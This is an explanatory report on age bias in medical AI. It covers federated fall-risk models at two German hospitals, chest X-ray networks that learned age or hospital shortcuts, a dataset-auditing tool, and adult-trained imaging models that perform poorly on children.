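The effect of equal trees is easiest to see in a model so simple that it gives everybody the same risk *p*. In each round the geriatric hospital's tree raises *p* by an amount proportional to 13.5% − *p*, and the university hospital's tree lowers it by an amount proportional to *p* − 1.1%. The two corrections cancel when

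$$p=\frac{13.5\%+1.1\%}{2}=7.3\%$$

Training on all the records in one place would give 1.3%, the share of all patients who fell. So bagging acts like giving much more weight to the smaller site's records, similar to counting the child care records nine times in the earlier example.

However, raising every patient's predicted risk by the same amount would not change the AUROC, so the geriatric trees must also have changed the ranking of the university patients. This could have happened in several ways. The geriatric trees were trained on people aged 62 to 102, so their age splits put a 25-year-old in the same group as a 62-year-old. Their splits on Tinetti scores send every university patient down the same branch. Their splits on diagnoses and procedures are based on frail patients and may not hold for a young person recovering from surgery. Exchanging trees was less likely to worsen predictions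 for the geriatric patients, because the university trees were trained on data that included 8,706 people aged 60 or over who fell, five times as many as the geriatric hospital had.

Nanevski and colleagues also explain the loss more broadly. Many federated methods assume that sites have similar data, but these two hospitals differed in their patients' ages and illnesses and in their record-keeping. An earlier version of the work, a January 2025 preprint, suggests that the size of the loss is not robust. In it, they counted 3,351 falls at the university hospital, a third of the later number, among almost the same number of patients. The separate model scored 0.930 there, close to its later score, but the federated one scored only 0.750. In the preprint they also blamed missing data, which resulted from merging the two hospitals' tables.

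The team did not train a model on both hospitals' records pooled in one place, so their results cannot separate any performance lost by mixing two kinds of patients from any lost through the federated procedure.

### Federated learning at other unlike sites

Evidence from Austria suggests that equal weighting can hurt a large site. In *Development and validation of random-forest based federated ensemble learning algorithms*, Veeranki, Hayn and colleagues (2026) predicted delirium, a state of acute confusion, from the records of 29,479 patients in eleven hospital networks. The sites differ more by hospital and specialism than by age, with mean ages between 63 and 71. The site that contributed the most patients, 6,624, specialises in geriatrics.

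Each network trained its own model, and the team averaged the predictions of all eleven. With equal weights, the AUROC for the geriatric site's patients fell to 0.831, from 0.911 with the site's own model. When the team weighted each model by its network's number of delirium cases, the geriatric site's weight rose from one eleventh to 47%, and its AUROC rose to 0.915. A single model trained on everyone's records reached 0.908 there, so the loss came from how the team combined the models, and pooling the patients did almost no harm to this site.

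The weights that worked better for the geriatric site did not help every network. At one network of 1,873 patients, the AUROC was 0.795 with its own model and 0.765 with weights based on delirium cases, although the confidence intervals overlap. The second-largest network also did better with its own model, at 0.776 against 0.750. The clearest gain was at a network with 740 patients, where the AUROC rose from 0.718 to 0.780. Veeranki and colleagues suggest that large hospitals may be better off with their own models and that small ones gain most from sharing.

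Weighting by size is the usual alternative, but it can fail too. *Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction* (Zhang, Deltadahl and colleagues, May 2026) describes a federation that ran inside two working institutions to predict iron deficiency from a routine blood count. This is still rare, and the paper cites a review in which only 5.2% of studies of federated learning in healthcare reported a real-life application. One site in the federation was a hospital in Amsterdam, where the median age was 63 for men and 58 for women. The other was the English blood service, whose donors had a median age of 46 for men and 41 for women. In the training records, 2.8% of the Amsterdam patients had iron deficiency, compared with 19.5% of the donors.

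The team compared local models with three ways of sharing a small neural network. Standard averaging weights each site by its number of records, and Amsterdam had about 1.4 times as many as the other hospital. FedProx also penalises a site's model for moving far from the shared model during local training. FedMAP learns the form of this penalty and gives more weight to sites whose models fit their own data well while staying close to the shared one.

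| AUROC | Amsterdam hospital | English blood donors |
|---|---|---|
| Local model | 0.947 | 0.856 |
| Averaging by size | 0.938 | 0.843 |
| FedProx | 0.945 | 0.849 |
| FedMAP | 0.959 | 0.867 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses under standard averaging to a shared model that leaned towards Amsterdam. That explains the donors' loss better than Amsterdam's, which was small enough for the confidence intervals to overlap. FedMAP's gains look more solid, but its reported interval at Amsterdam is about a twentieth as wide as the local model's on the same test patients, so it probably leaves out the uncertainty from the limited sample of patients. The team did not test the differences for significance.

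The sites differed in much more than age. The donors were healthy and all had their iron stores measured, while the hospital tested only patients with a clinical reason, and inflammation distorted many of their results. Zhang and colleagues did not report results by age group. They also did not check calibration, where one would expect a shared model to go wrong when one site's base rate is seven times the other's. They recommend checking calibration at each site before any clinical use.

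Only one of these experiments divided patients directly by age, and it was a simulation. In *On the Impact of Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning Environments*, Milasheuski, Barbieri and colleagues (2024) split a public dataset of 5,110 stroke records into six artificial sites, each with its own age range. When the sites had equal numbers of records, standard averaging reached 69% accuracy after 50 rounds, compared with 81% for training on all the records in one place. When the sites' age ranges were equally wide instead, averaging reached 57% and central training again reached 81%.

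A method called SCAFFOLD almost closed the gap, with 80% and 79%. Each site estimates how its own updates tend to differ from the average and corrects for this as it trains. In this simulation, splitting the records by age made the standard federated procedure perform much worse but did not make the combined records less useful. But all the records came from one dataset, so a given age carried the same risk at every artificial site. The risk at a given age clearly differed between the two German hospitals, and central training also has difficulties when developers add whole hospitals with such differences.

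Some researchers leave unusual sites out of training. Scheltjens, Wamba Momo and colleagues, in *Client Recruitment for Federated Learning in ICU Length of Stay Prediction*, scored 189 American hospitals by how far their patients' lengths of stay differed from the overall pattern and by how few records they had. A federated model trained on the 54 most representative hospitals predicted better, on test patients from all 189, than one trained on every hospital. A small geriatric hospital with twelve times the usual fall rate would score badly on both counts. Its patients would get predictions from a model trained without data from their hospital, and an average over all the hospitals could hide the resulting errors.

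### Error rates by age and the 80% rule

Nanevski and colleagues also looked for an age skew within each hospital. They set a threshold using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and compared false negative and false discovery rates between age groups. They judged the differences by the 80% rule, under which two groups count as fairly served if the ratio of their rates is between 0.8 and 1.25. The rule comes from American employment guidelines, where it applies to employers' selection rates for different groups.

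The result of the ratio test can depend on whether it compares precision or the false discovery rate. If 20% of flags are correct in one group and 10% in another, the ratio of precision is 0.5, which clearly fails. The false discovery rates are 80% and 90%, and their ratio of 1.125 passes. Nanevski and colleagues chose the false discovery rate because ratios of very small numbers are unstable. That is a sensible reason, but the choice also makes the test easier to pass when most flags are false.

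At the university hospital, the reference was ages 30 to 40, the largest group. Every group over 40 had a false discovery rate about 1.3 to 2.0 times the reference group's, outside the permitted range. The false negative ratios were all within it. The last column below shows approximate results with ages 80 to 90, the group with the most falls, as the reference.

| Age | Patients who fell | False discovery ratio to ages 30–40 (90% interval) | Approximate ratio to ages 80–90 |
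|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 | 144 | 0.86 (0.30–1.40) | 0.59 |
| 30–40 | 316 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 40–50 | 427 | 1.27 (0.65–1.53) | 0.88 |
| 50–60 | 846 | 1.42 (0.96–1.54) | 0.98 |
| 60–70 | 1,577 | 1.44 (0.96–1.61) | 0.99 |
| 70–80 | 2,366 | 1.45 (0.93–1.69) | 1.00 |
| 80–90 | 3,061 | 1.45 (0.95–1.63) | 1 |
| 90–100 | 1,449 | 1.39 (0.96–1.59) | 0.96 |
| 100–110 | 249 | 1.37 (0.95–1.58) | 0.94 |
| 110–120 | 4 | 2.00 (1.32–2.28) | 1.38 |

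With the older reference group, every age group from 40 to 110 passes, and only the under-40s differ, with fewer false alarms. With the younger reference group, the same data suggest that the model treats most older patients unfairly. The intervals are also wide. They run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of only five folds, and for every group between 40 and 110 they include 1, the value for no difference.

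Only the oldest group, which includes four people who fell, has an interval that excludes 1. Some patients in this group may be younger than their recorded ages. The university hospital's records list 222 patients as 110 or older, which is implausible for one hospital, and the preprint gave a maximum age of 124, two years more than the longest verified human life.

The results for this tiny group hint at the error rates behind the ratios. Its false negative ratio varied only from 1.13 to 1.19 across folds, which suggests that the model missed all four falls. If so, it also missed about 88% of the falls at ages 30 to 40 and about 73% at ages 80 to 90. The ratio of those two rates is 0.83, which passes the 80% rule.

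At the geriatric hospital, each age group's false negative and false discovery rates were compared with those of patients aged 80 to 90. Groups from 60 to 100 passed on both measures, but patients aged 100 or more failed on both, with ratios of 1.59 for false negatives and 1.62 for false discoveries. Only twelve patients were in that group, and three of them fell. If the model missed all three falls, the reference group's false negative rate was about 63%, and finding one of the three would have lowered the ratio to about 1.06, a pass. In the preprint, which had the same numbers of patients and falls at this hospital, the model found a larger share of falls among patients aged 100 or more than among those aged 90 to 100, but in the published figures it found a smaller share. A useful audit needs far more than twelve patients in each age group.

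The team also compared age groups using Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which check whether one group's scores are consistently higher than another's across paired measurements, and found no significant differences. This is weak evidence of fairness. In the preprint, the pairs were the five folds, and an exact two-sided test on five pairs cannot give a p-value below 2/2⁵, or 0.0625. No gap between age groups, however large, could have reached the usual 0.05 level. Nanevski and colleagues suggest that the sample may have been too small.

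After federated learning failed to help, the team continued with models trained on only one hospital's records each, and all of these age comparisons used those models. Combining the sites therefore cannot have caused the age gaps. The team did not publish error rates by age for the federated model, so there is no way to know whether its drop in performance at the university hospital mainly affected younger or older patients.

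### Falls that nurses prevented

Nanevski and colleagues point out that preventive care distorts the recorded outcome. Nurses at both hospitals assessed patients' fall risk on admission and at least every five days, and took measures to protect those at high risk. If these measures prevented a patient's fall, the records list that patient as someone who didn't fall.

Suppose 100 patients each have a 30% risk of falling without help, and all of them get help that halves the risk. About 15 fall, and the model learns to predict 15%. That is correct for patients who get the help, but if a ward withdrew the help because of this prediction, about 30 would fall. The records also make the nurses' rules look worse than they are, because every correct warning that prevented a fall counts as a false alarm.

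The same bias affects the comparison between age groups. If older patients received more preventive care, more of the model's flags for them would look false, which could explain some of the higher false discovery rates after age 40 at the university hospital. A study that followed new patients would have the same problem, because standards of care would also require it to help those at high risk.

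## Chest X-ray models that learned to tell children from adults

Both German hospitals had patients who fell and patients who didn't, so a model could learn something about falls from either one. Pooling is more dangerous when all the patients with a disease come from one site and all the patients without it come from another. If one site also treats children and the other adults, a model can get every training label right just by telling the two age groups apart. Researchers would call age a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the label only because of how the training data was assembled.

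Maleki, Ovens and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Machine Learning Models*, built such a dataset on purpose. They took 3,883 chest X-rays of children with pneumonia from a children's hospital in Guangzhou, China. Their 8,851 normal X-rays showed healthy adults and came from a collection that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) released for a pneumonia-detection contest. They trained a neural network to separate pneumonia from normal, then tested it on held-out images from the same mixture. Its precision was 97.9% and its recall 99.5%, which gives an F1 score of

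$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot 0.979\cdot 0.995}{0.979+0.995}=98.7\%$$

They then ran the network on 1,349 X-rays of healthy children from the Guangzhou collection, none of which they had used in training. It classified 52 of them (3.86%) correctly and labelled the other 1,297 as pneumonia. Random guessing would have got about half right. A score this close to zero means the network was consistently applying a rule that was wrong for healthy children.

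### What the attribution map showed

To see what the network relied on, Maleki and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that divides a prediction among the pixels of an image. It starts from a blank image $x'$ and fades it gradually into the real X-ray $x$. Along the way it measures how much a small change in the brightness of pixel *i* would change the network's output $F$, and adds up the effects:

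$$\text{attribution}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

All the pixel attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the X-ray and the blank image, so a map of them shows which parts of the X-ray led to the answer "pneumonia".

Pneumonia shows up on an X-ray as cloudy patches in the lungs. The published map, from one healthy child whom the network labelled as having pneumonia, highlights anatomical structures and the position of the body, which differ greatly between children and adults. A single map is weak evidence about 1,297 errors, and it shows which parts of the image influenced the prediction but not what about them mattered. The test on healthy children is much stronger evidence, and the map is consistent with it.

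Neither result proves that the network recognised age. The healthy children came from the same collection as the children with pneumonia, so the network may also have recognised something about the Guangzhou images, such as their contrast or a marker in the corner. The dataset's entry in an RSNA catalogue, *Batch x-ray* (Maleki, Ovens and colleagues, 2022), notes that diagnosis is confounded with both source and age group. X-rays of healthy children from a different hospital would help separate the two explanations. A network that mostly recognised Guangzhou's images might classify those children as healthy, but it would probably classify sick children from that hospital as healthy too.

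### Why held-out images could not reveal the fault

Developers usually test a model on a random part of their data that they set aside. This reveals overfitting, but not a shortcut that works throughout the pooled data. The table compares the true diagnoses with the predictions of a rule that labels every child ill and every adult healthy.

| | Images in the pool | Correct answer | Age rule's answer |
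|---|---|---|---|
| Children with pneumonia | 3,883 | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Healthy adults | 8,851 | Normal | Normal |
| Healthy children | 0 | Normal | Pneumonia |
| Adults with pneumonia | 0 | Pneumonia | Normal |

The age rule classifies every image in the pool correctly, so it makes no errors on any random sample of the pool, however large. The training loss does not distinguish the age rule from real pneumonia detection, since both bring it close to zero. A network tends to learn the easier rule, and the size and shape of a child's chest are easier to recognise than a faint shadow in a lung.

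Only tests on adults with pneumonia and healthy children can show whether a model detects pneumonia or age. Maleki and colleagues tested healthy children but not adults with pneumonia, for whom relying on age would do more harm because sick people would be sent home. A developer also could not compute an AUROC for children without at least one healthy child to compare with the sick ones. The quickest check is to count patients by age and diagnosis before training and look for combinations with no patients.

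The remedies from the nursing home example do not work here. Reweighting can't fill a cell that has no records. Adding age as an input removed nearly all of the tenfold error for feverish children there, but in this pool it would let the network predict the label from age alone.

### Covid-19 detectors with children as controls

Maleki and colleagues think a medical expert would be unlikely to accept a comparison between sick children and healthy adults. But they cite a 2021 review of covid-19 models by Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, which found that some published studies had made the reverse comparison, using normal images from healthy children and covid-19 images from adults. A network that learned to detect age instead of disease from these images would tend to call healthy adults infected and infected children healthy.

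A milder version occurs in COVIDx, a public dataset that merges five collections of chest X-rays into three classes: normal, covid-19 and other pneumonia. Harkness, Hall and colleagues, in *The Pitfalls of Using Open Data to Develop Deep Learning Solutions*, found that almost all its images of children were in the other pneumonia class, so a network could rule out covid-19 for a child without using any information from the lungs. They trained three published models on COVIDx and tested them on its own test images, on a mixture of two other public collections, and on X-rays from hospitals in Leeds.

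| Accuracy | COVIDx test images | Other public collections | Leeds hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet | 88% | 43% | 45% |
| CoroNet | 88% | 35% | 22% |
| COVID-Net | 86% | 38% | 44% |

Of the 1,369 Leeds images, 611 showed patients with covid-19. A program that labeled every image "covid-19" would have scored 45%, as good as the best of the three models.

Harkness and colleagues say that the children's images probably caused significant confounding, but their counts suggest that age explains little of the drop. Their training set had 4,347 images of other pneumonia, and 4,305 of these came from the RSNA collection. They name a different collection as the only significant source of children's images, so only about 40 images, or 1% of the class, could be of children.

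Other faults affected far more images. Only 264 of the 4,305 RSNA images were originally labelled as pneumonia, and the rest showed other problems such as fluid around the lungs or emphysema. The "normal" class left out patients with other lung diseases, which made it unrealistically easy to recognise. X-rays in one covid-19 collection consistently contained disk-shaped markers. Image sizes varied by source, from 299 to 1,024 pixels across. A clinical review of 500 prediction heat maps for the COVIDx test images found that the models often relied on bones and soft tissue.

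COVIDx does not include patients' ages, so its users cannot measure errors by age group or correct for age during training. Harkness and colleagues expect the same problem in other datasets that combine old X-ray collections with new covid-19 ones.

These detectors also learned shortcuts that did not involve children. In the title of a 2021 paper, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee wrote that covid-19 detection systems select "shortcuts over signal". In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues cite that paper for such systems' use of digital watermarks on X-rays.

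### Networks that recognise the hospital

Hospitals rarely separate sick patients from healthy ones as completely as Maleki and colleagues' pool did, but a difference in disease rates between hospitals is enough to create a shortcut. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) showed this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems.

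| | Images | Mean age | Labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 47 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai, New York | 42,396 | 63 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 50 | 1.0% |

Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate has at least two likely causes. Most of its images came from portable machines, which hospitals use for inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department. The labelling method also counted an image as pneumonia whenever the radiologist reported it as a possibility.

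A network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. One strong cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But the network did not need the token, since in a sample of NIH images, about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

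Knowing which hospital an image came from helps a lot in predicting pneumonia when the test set mixes NIH and Mount Sinai images. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia in the two collections but only 20% of those without it. Ranking the test images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

The pneumonia model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on that mixed test set, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Models trained at just one hospital had scored 0.802 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.750 on the NIH's, so pooling hardly changed the ranking of patients within either hospital. The pooled model scored 0.815 on images from Indiana, which it was not trained on.

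The effect on false alarms is larger than the AUROCs suggest. Zech and colleagues set a threshold for each test set so that the model caught 95% of the pneumonia cases. The model wrongly flagged 29% of the patients without pneumonia in the mixed set, but 77% in the separate NIH set and 55% in the separate Mount Sinai set. The mixed figure can be lower than both because a single threshold can sit above most of the NIH predictions. The model then misses many of the NIH pneumonia cases, but these are under a tenth of the total, so it can still catch 95% overall. Zech and colleagues did not report results by age, but the NIH patients were on average 16 years younger, so such missed cases would mostly be in the younger population.

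These results show that the network could have used the hospital as a shortcut, but they don't show that it did. To test this, Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only how the cases were divided between the hospitals differed.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, both hospitals mixed | AUROC, Indiana |
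|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on the mixed test set. When the pooled hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the model scored almost the same on the mixed set and in Indiana. The inflation on the mixed set is well established. The decline in Indiana is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and the confidence interval for its lowest score (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps with the one for equal rates (0.645 to 0.819).

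Restricting a model to one hospital does not remove the problem. Zech and colleagues' networks also separated Mount Sinai's inpatient images from its emergency department images, with no errors in 6,254. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital had stored the emergency images with inverted colours, which the researchers discovered only when they went through the images by hand. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% among inpatients and 32.8% in the emergency department.

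### Public collections in 2025

Researchers still train models on the large public collections, and networks can still tell these collections apart. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained a network to identify which of four collections an image came from: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, ChestX-ray14 from the NIH or PadChest from Spain. It was right for 98.5% of images on average, compared with 25% for guessing. They used only X-rays taken from the same direction, so the network must have used other differences, such as scanners, image processing or text printed on the picture.

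The collections differ in patient age and in disease. In the subsets that Rafferty and Rajan used, 63% of PadChest's patients were over 65, compared with 12% in ChestX-ray14. Collapsed lungs made up 10% of the diagnoses in CheXpert and 0.2% in PadChest. A network trained on pooled images from CheXpert and PadChest could learn that an image with PadChest's features almost never shows a collapsed lung, and most of the people affected by that shortcut would be old.

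Rafferty and Rajan trained a separate model on each collection, rather than one model on such a pool, and tested each by age group on images from the same collection. MIMIC-CXR is missing from the table because it does not include patient ages.

| | Under 40: share of patients | AUROC | 40–64: share of patients | AUROC | 65 and over: share of patients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 19% | 0.597 | 49% | 0.883 | 32% | 0.746 |
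| ChestX-ray14 | 32% | 0.851 | 56% | 0.938 | 12% | 0.612 |
| PadChest | 6% | 0.682 | 31% | 0.966 | 63% | 0.824 |

One proposed explanation for the gaps is that some age groups supplied fewer images. That fits CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, where the middle group is the largest and has the highest score, but not PadChest, which had twice as many patients over 65 as in the middle group but a much lower AUROC for the older patients. Older lungs often show several problems at once, which may make them harder to classify regardless of sample size.

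The scores for the smallest groups are also unreliable. PadChest's test set had about 2,080 images, of which roughly 130 came from people under 40. Each score is an average over six labels, and one label, collapsed lung, had only 48 images in the whole PadChest subset.

### Looking for shortcuts before training

Zech and colleagues found the inverted colours, and Harkness and colleagues found the disk-shaped markers, by looking through images. Drenkow and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), have built a tool called G-AUDIT that automates part of this search. It examines a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. The paper appeared as a preprint in March 2025, and ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) covered the tool in July 2026.

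G-AUDIT gives two scores to every recorded attribute *A*, such as age, clinic or image size. Utility measures how much knowing the attribute reduces the uncertainty about the label *Y*:

$$MI(A;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid A)$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no label, it runs from 0 when the answer is certain to 1 bit when both answers are equally likely. The tool then adjusts the result for chance. Detectability measures how well a separately trained model can predict the attribute from the input, such as the X-ray. An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut, because it helps predict the label and a network can find it in the input.

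In Maleki and colleagues' pool, age group has the highest possible utility because it removes all uncertainty about the diagnosis. Adding the 1,349 healthy children would reduce this to 64% of the uncertainty, but every adult would still be healthy. A network trained on the larger pool would have to learn what pneumonia looks like in children, but it could call every adult normal unless the pool also included adults with pneumonia.

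G-AUDIT's detectability score would be hard to interpret for this pool. When a disease changes the image, as pneumonia does, G-AUDIT trains its attribute model separately on the images with each label, so that the model can't use signs of the disease to predict the attribute. All the pneumonia images in the pool show children, so there would be no adults with pneumonia for comparison.

Drenkow and colleagues tested the tool on three datasets, none of them chest X-rays. One was a public set of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, where the task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

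| Attribute of the skin photographs | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |

Image size has nothing to do with cancer, but it can indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. The original size was still easy to detect after Drenkow and colleagues had resized all the images to the same dimensions. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026) gives the example of one clinic that specialises in cancer and another in general dermatology. The cancer clinic's photographs often include a ruler for measuring growths, so a model may underestimate the risk in a smartphone photograph without one.

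Age was almost as informative about skin cancer as image size was, but the model could barely detect age in the photographs. Chest X-rays show age much more clearly, at least for telling children from adults, so an audit of skin images is a poor guide to what an X-ray network can detect.

Drenkow and colleagues also estimated how much a shortcut could hurt a model's performance. They added an artificial mark to the images, controlled how often it matched the label, and trained a model. They then tested the model on images where the mark always indicated the wrong label. When the mark was as informative as image size, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and always misleading in the test.

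Another test involved predicting death from 34,386 intensive care records. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature, much like the blank Tinetti columns in the German fall data.

The remaining dataset had 5,201 passages from doctors' notes that might contain stigmatising language. It included patients' race and sex but not their age. In two of its three tasks, the medical specialty was more informative about the label than either race or sex.

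The two scores cannot show whether an attribute is a legitimate predictor. Age, for example, affects the risk of many diseases, and Drenkow and colleagues leave it to experts to decide which of the flagged attributes are flaws in the data. The tool can also test only the attributes recorded in the dataset. For COVIDx, it could test whether the source collection reveals the diagnosis, but not whether age does.

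## Adult-trained imaging models used on children

In Maleki and colleagues' pooled dataset, all the children had the same diagnosis. Many imaging models simply have so few children in their training data that errors on them barely affect the average training loss.

Many developers start from public imaging datasets, in which children are scarce. In *Underrepresentation of children in public medical imaging datasets*, Zamora Hua, Heller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 203 public datasets of X-rays, CT, MRI, ultrasound and other scans. A third lacked patient ages, according to AuntMinnie's news report on the study, *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets*. In the 135 datasets with usable ages, 6,026 of 512,608 patients (1.2%) were children, whereas children account for about 4% of imaging examinations in the United States. Only five datasets consisted of children alone.

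The 4% is a 2016 figure from seven American healthcare systems, according to the study's preprint, *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025). It is a share of examinations rather than patients, and is only roughly comparable with the datasets, which come from many countries. The review also left out datasets that require the owner's approval to download, including most collections of childhood cancers. Hospitals hold more children's scans than these counts suggest, but outside developers can't easily get them.

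The shortage of children's images varies by type of scan. The ratios below come from *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (2026), a post by Cincinnati Children's, the hospital that led the study. If 4% of the images were of children, there would be 24 adult images for every image of a child.

| Type of scan | Adult images per child's image | Children's share |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | 6 | 14% |
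| X-ray | 128 | 0.8% |
| MRI | 298 | 0.3% |
| CT | 317 | 0.3% |

Some of this variation reflects ordinary medical practice. Doctors prefer ultrasound for children because it involves no radiation, and older adults have more CT and MRI scans to look for cancer. The X-ray ratio is the least stable of the four. It was 47 to 1 in the preprint, while the MRI and CT ratios were almost the same as in the published paper. In the preprint, 70% of the children's X-rays came from a single collection for estimating bone age, which isn't useful for training a chest model. All the children's ultrasound images also came from one collection.

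Merging datasets often removes the ages that a developer would need to notice the problem. Of the datasets in the preprint, 16 reused images from other public datasets. Eight of those drew on sources that recorded ages, and all eight dropped them. The training data for MedSAM, a general model that outlines structures in medical images, combined 26 datasets and included an estimated 14 children among 8,508 patients.

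### False alarms for enlarged hearts

To see what this shortage can lead to, Zamora Hua and colleagues trained neural networks to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on chest X-rays. They trained one network on each of four mostly adult collections, two from the United States, one from Spain and one from Hanoi. For each network they chose the threshold that gave the highest value of

$$J=\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1$$

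on adult images, where specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the network correctly leaves unflagged. They then ran the networks on healthy adults and on healthy children aged 0 to 10 from a children's hospital in Vietnam. Every flag in these two groups was a false positive.

The false positive rate had no consistent trend with age among healthy adults. Among the children, it was highest under age two and fell steadily with age, regardless of which collection the network had trained on. Lu, Hua and Erdman, three members of the team, write in a Microsoft Research blog post that the error rate reached 50% at ages 0 to 1. After adjusting for differences between the networks, the team found a correlation of −0.93 between a child's age and the false positive rate, where −1 would mean a perfect straight-line decline.

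A 50% false positive rate would make the network useless for screening infants. If 2% of infants had an enlarged heart and the network found all of them, 96% of its flags would still be false.

The youngest children still had the highest false positive rates after the team adjusted for image quality, which might have explained the errors. Radiographers use less radiation for children, which can lower contrast. The team therefore used histogram matching, which changes the brightness values in one image so that they are distributed like those in another.

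Anatomy is a more likely cause. Radiologists judge heart size by the cardiothoracic ratio, which is the maximum width of the heart's shadow divided by the maximum width of the chest. In adults, they commonly treat a ratio above 0.5 as enlarged. Young children have larger hearts relative to their chests, so radiologists accept a higher ratio. A network trained on adults to associate a wide heart shadow with disease would apply the same rule to infants and could label healthy hearts as enlarged.

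The thymus, a gland in front of the heart that is large in infants and shrinks later, may add to the problem. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025), a study of a commercial tool, suggests that software could mistake the gland's shadow for an enlarged heart. Zamora Hua and colleagues' test can't separate the two causes. Researchers could separate them by measuring the cardiothoracic ratio in each image and checking whether the networks flag infants more often than older children with the same ratio.

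The test also cannot completely separate the effect of age from that of the hospital, because all the children came from one hospital. A difference between hospitals could raise the false positive rate for all the children. It would not easily explain why the rate fell with age within that hospital, unless staff there X-rayed infants differently from older children.

No child in the test was ill, which is the larger gap in the evidence. The results therefore cannot be used to calculate a false negative rate or AUROC for children, or to check calibration. A network that flags half of all healthy infants might still give sick infants higher scores, and a higher threshold for infants would then remove many false alarms. If it scores healthy and sick infants alike, changing the threshold would not help.

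Adult-trained models can also miss disease in children, which is the more dangerous error. Muringathuparambil, Maharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*, tried MedGemma, a general medical model that describes images in words. It reported a normal heart size on an X-ray of an infant with a large amount of fluid around the heart and a plainly enlarged heart shadow. This is only one case, and MedGemma is a different sort of model.

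### Whether foundation models narrowed the gap

The heart-size result fits most earlier research. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that tested unmodified adult-trained tools on children. All but two reported worse performance in children, and the largest losses were at age two and under. One pneumonia classifier's AUROC fell from 0.95 in adults to 0.82 in children.

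Some of these losses occur because the children's cases are harder. One program for detecting lung nodules on CT scans found 95.5% of them in adults and 53.1% in children, but the children's nodules averaged 5.4 mm in diameter, half the adult average. A model that classifies thyroid nodules on ultrasound did about as well in children (AUROC 0.913 to 0.929) as in earlier adult studies (0.922 to 0.938).

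Most of the models in the review learned one task from one collection of images. Foundation models are large models that developers first train on large, varied collections and then adapt to particular tasks. This broader training might make them less dependent on adult anatomy. Inácio, Proença and Neves tested this in *From Adults to Children* (October 2026) with six foundation models and two older networks.

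They adapted all eight models using only adult chest X-rays from VinDr-CXR, the Hanoi collection, and tested them on other adults from it and on children from PediCXR, the Vietnamese collection that Zamora Hua and colleagues used. The models predicted five labels: no finding, pneumonia, tuberculosis, lung tumour and other diseases. The score is the unweighted average of the five AUROCs.

Inácio and colleagues varied how much of each model they trained on adult X-rays. In linear probing, they froze the model and trained only a simple final layer on top of it. In an intermediate version, they also retrained the model's last block or stage. In full fine-tuning, they retrained every parameter.

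| Average AUROC | Trained first on | Linear probing: adults | Linear probing: children | Full fine-tuning: adults | Full fine-tuning: children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 (older network) | Everyday photographs | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| EfficientNet-B0 (older network) | Everyday photographs | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| CLIP | General images with text | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
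| DINOv2 | General images | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| BiomedCLIP | Biomedical images with text | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| MedCLIP | Medical images with text | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| BioViL-T | Chest X-rays with reports | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

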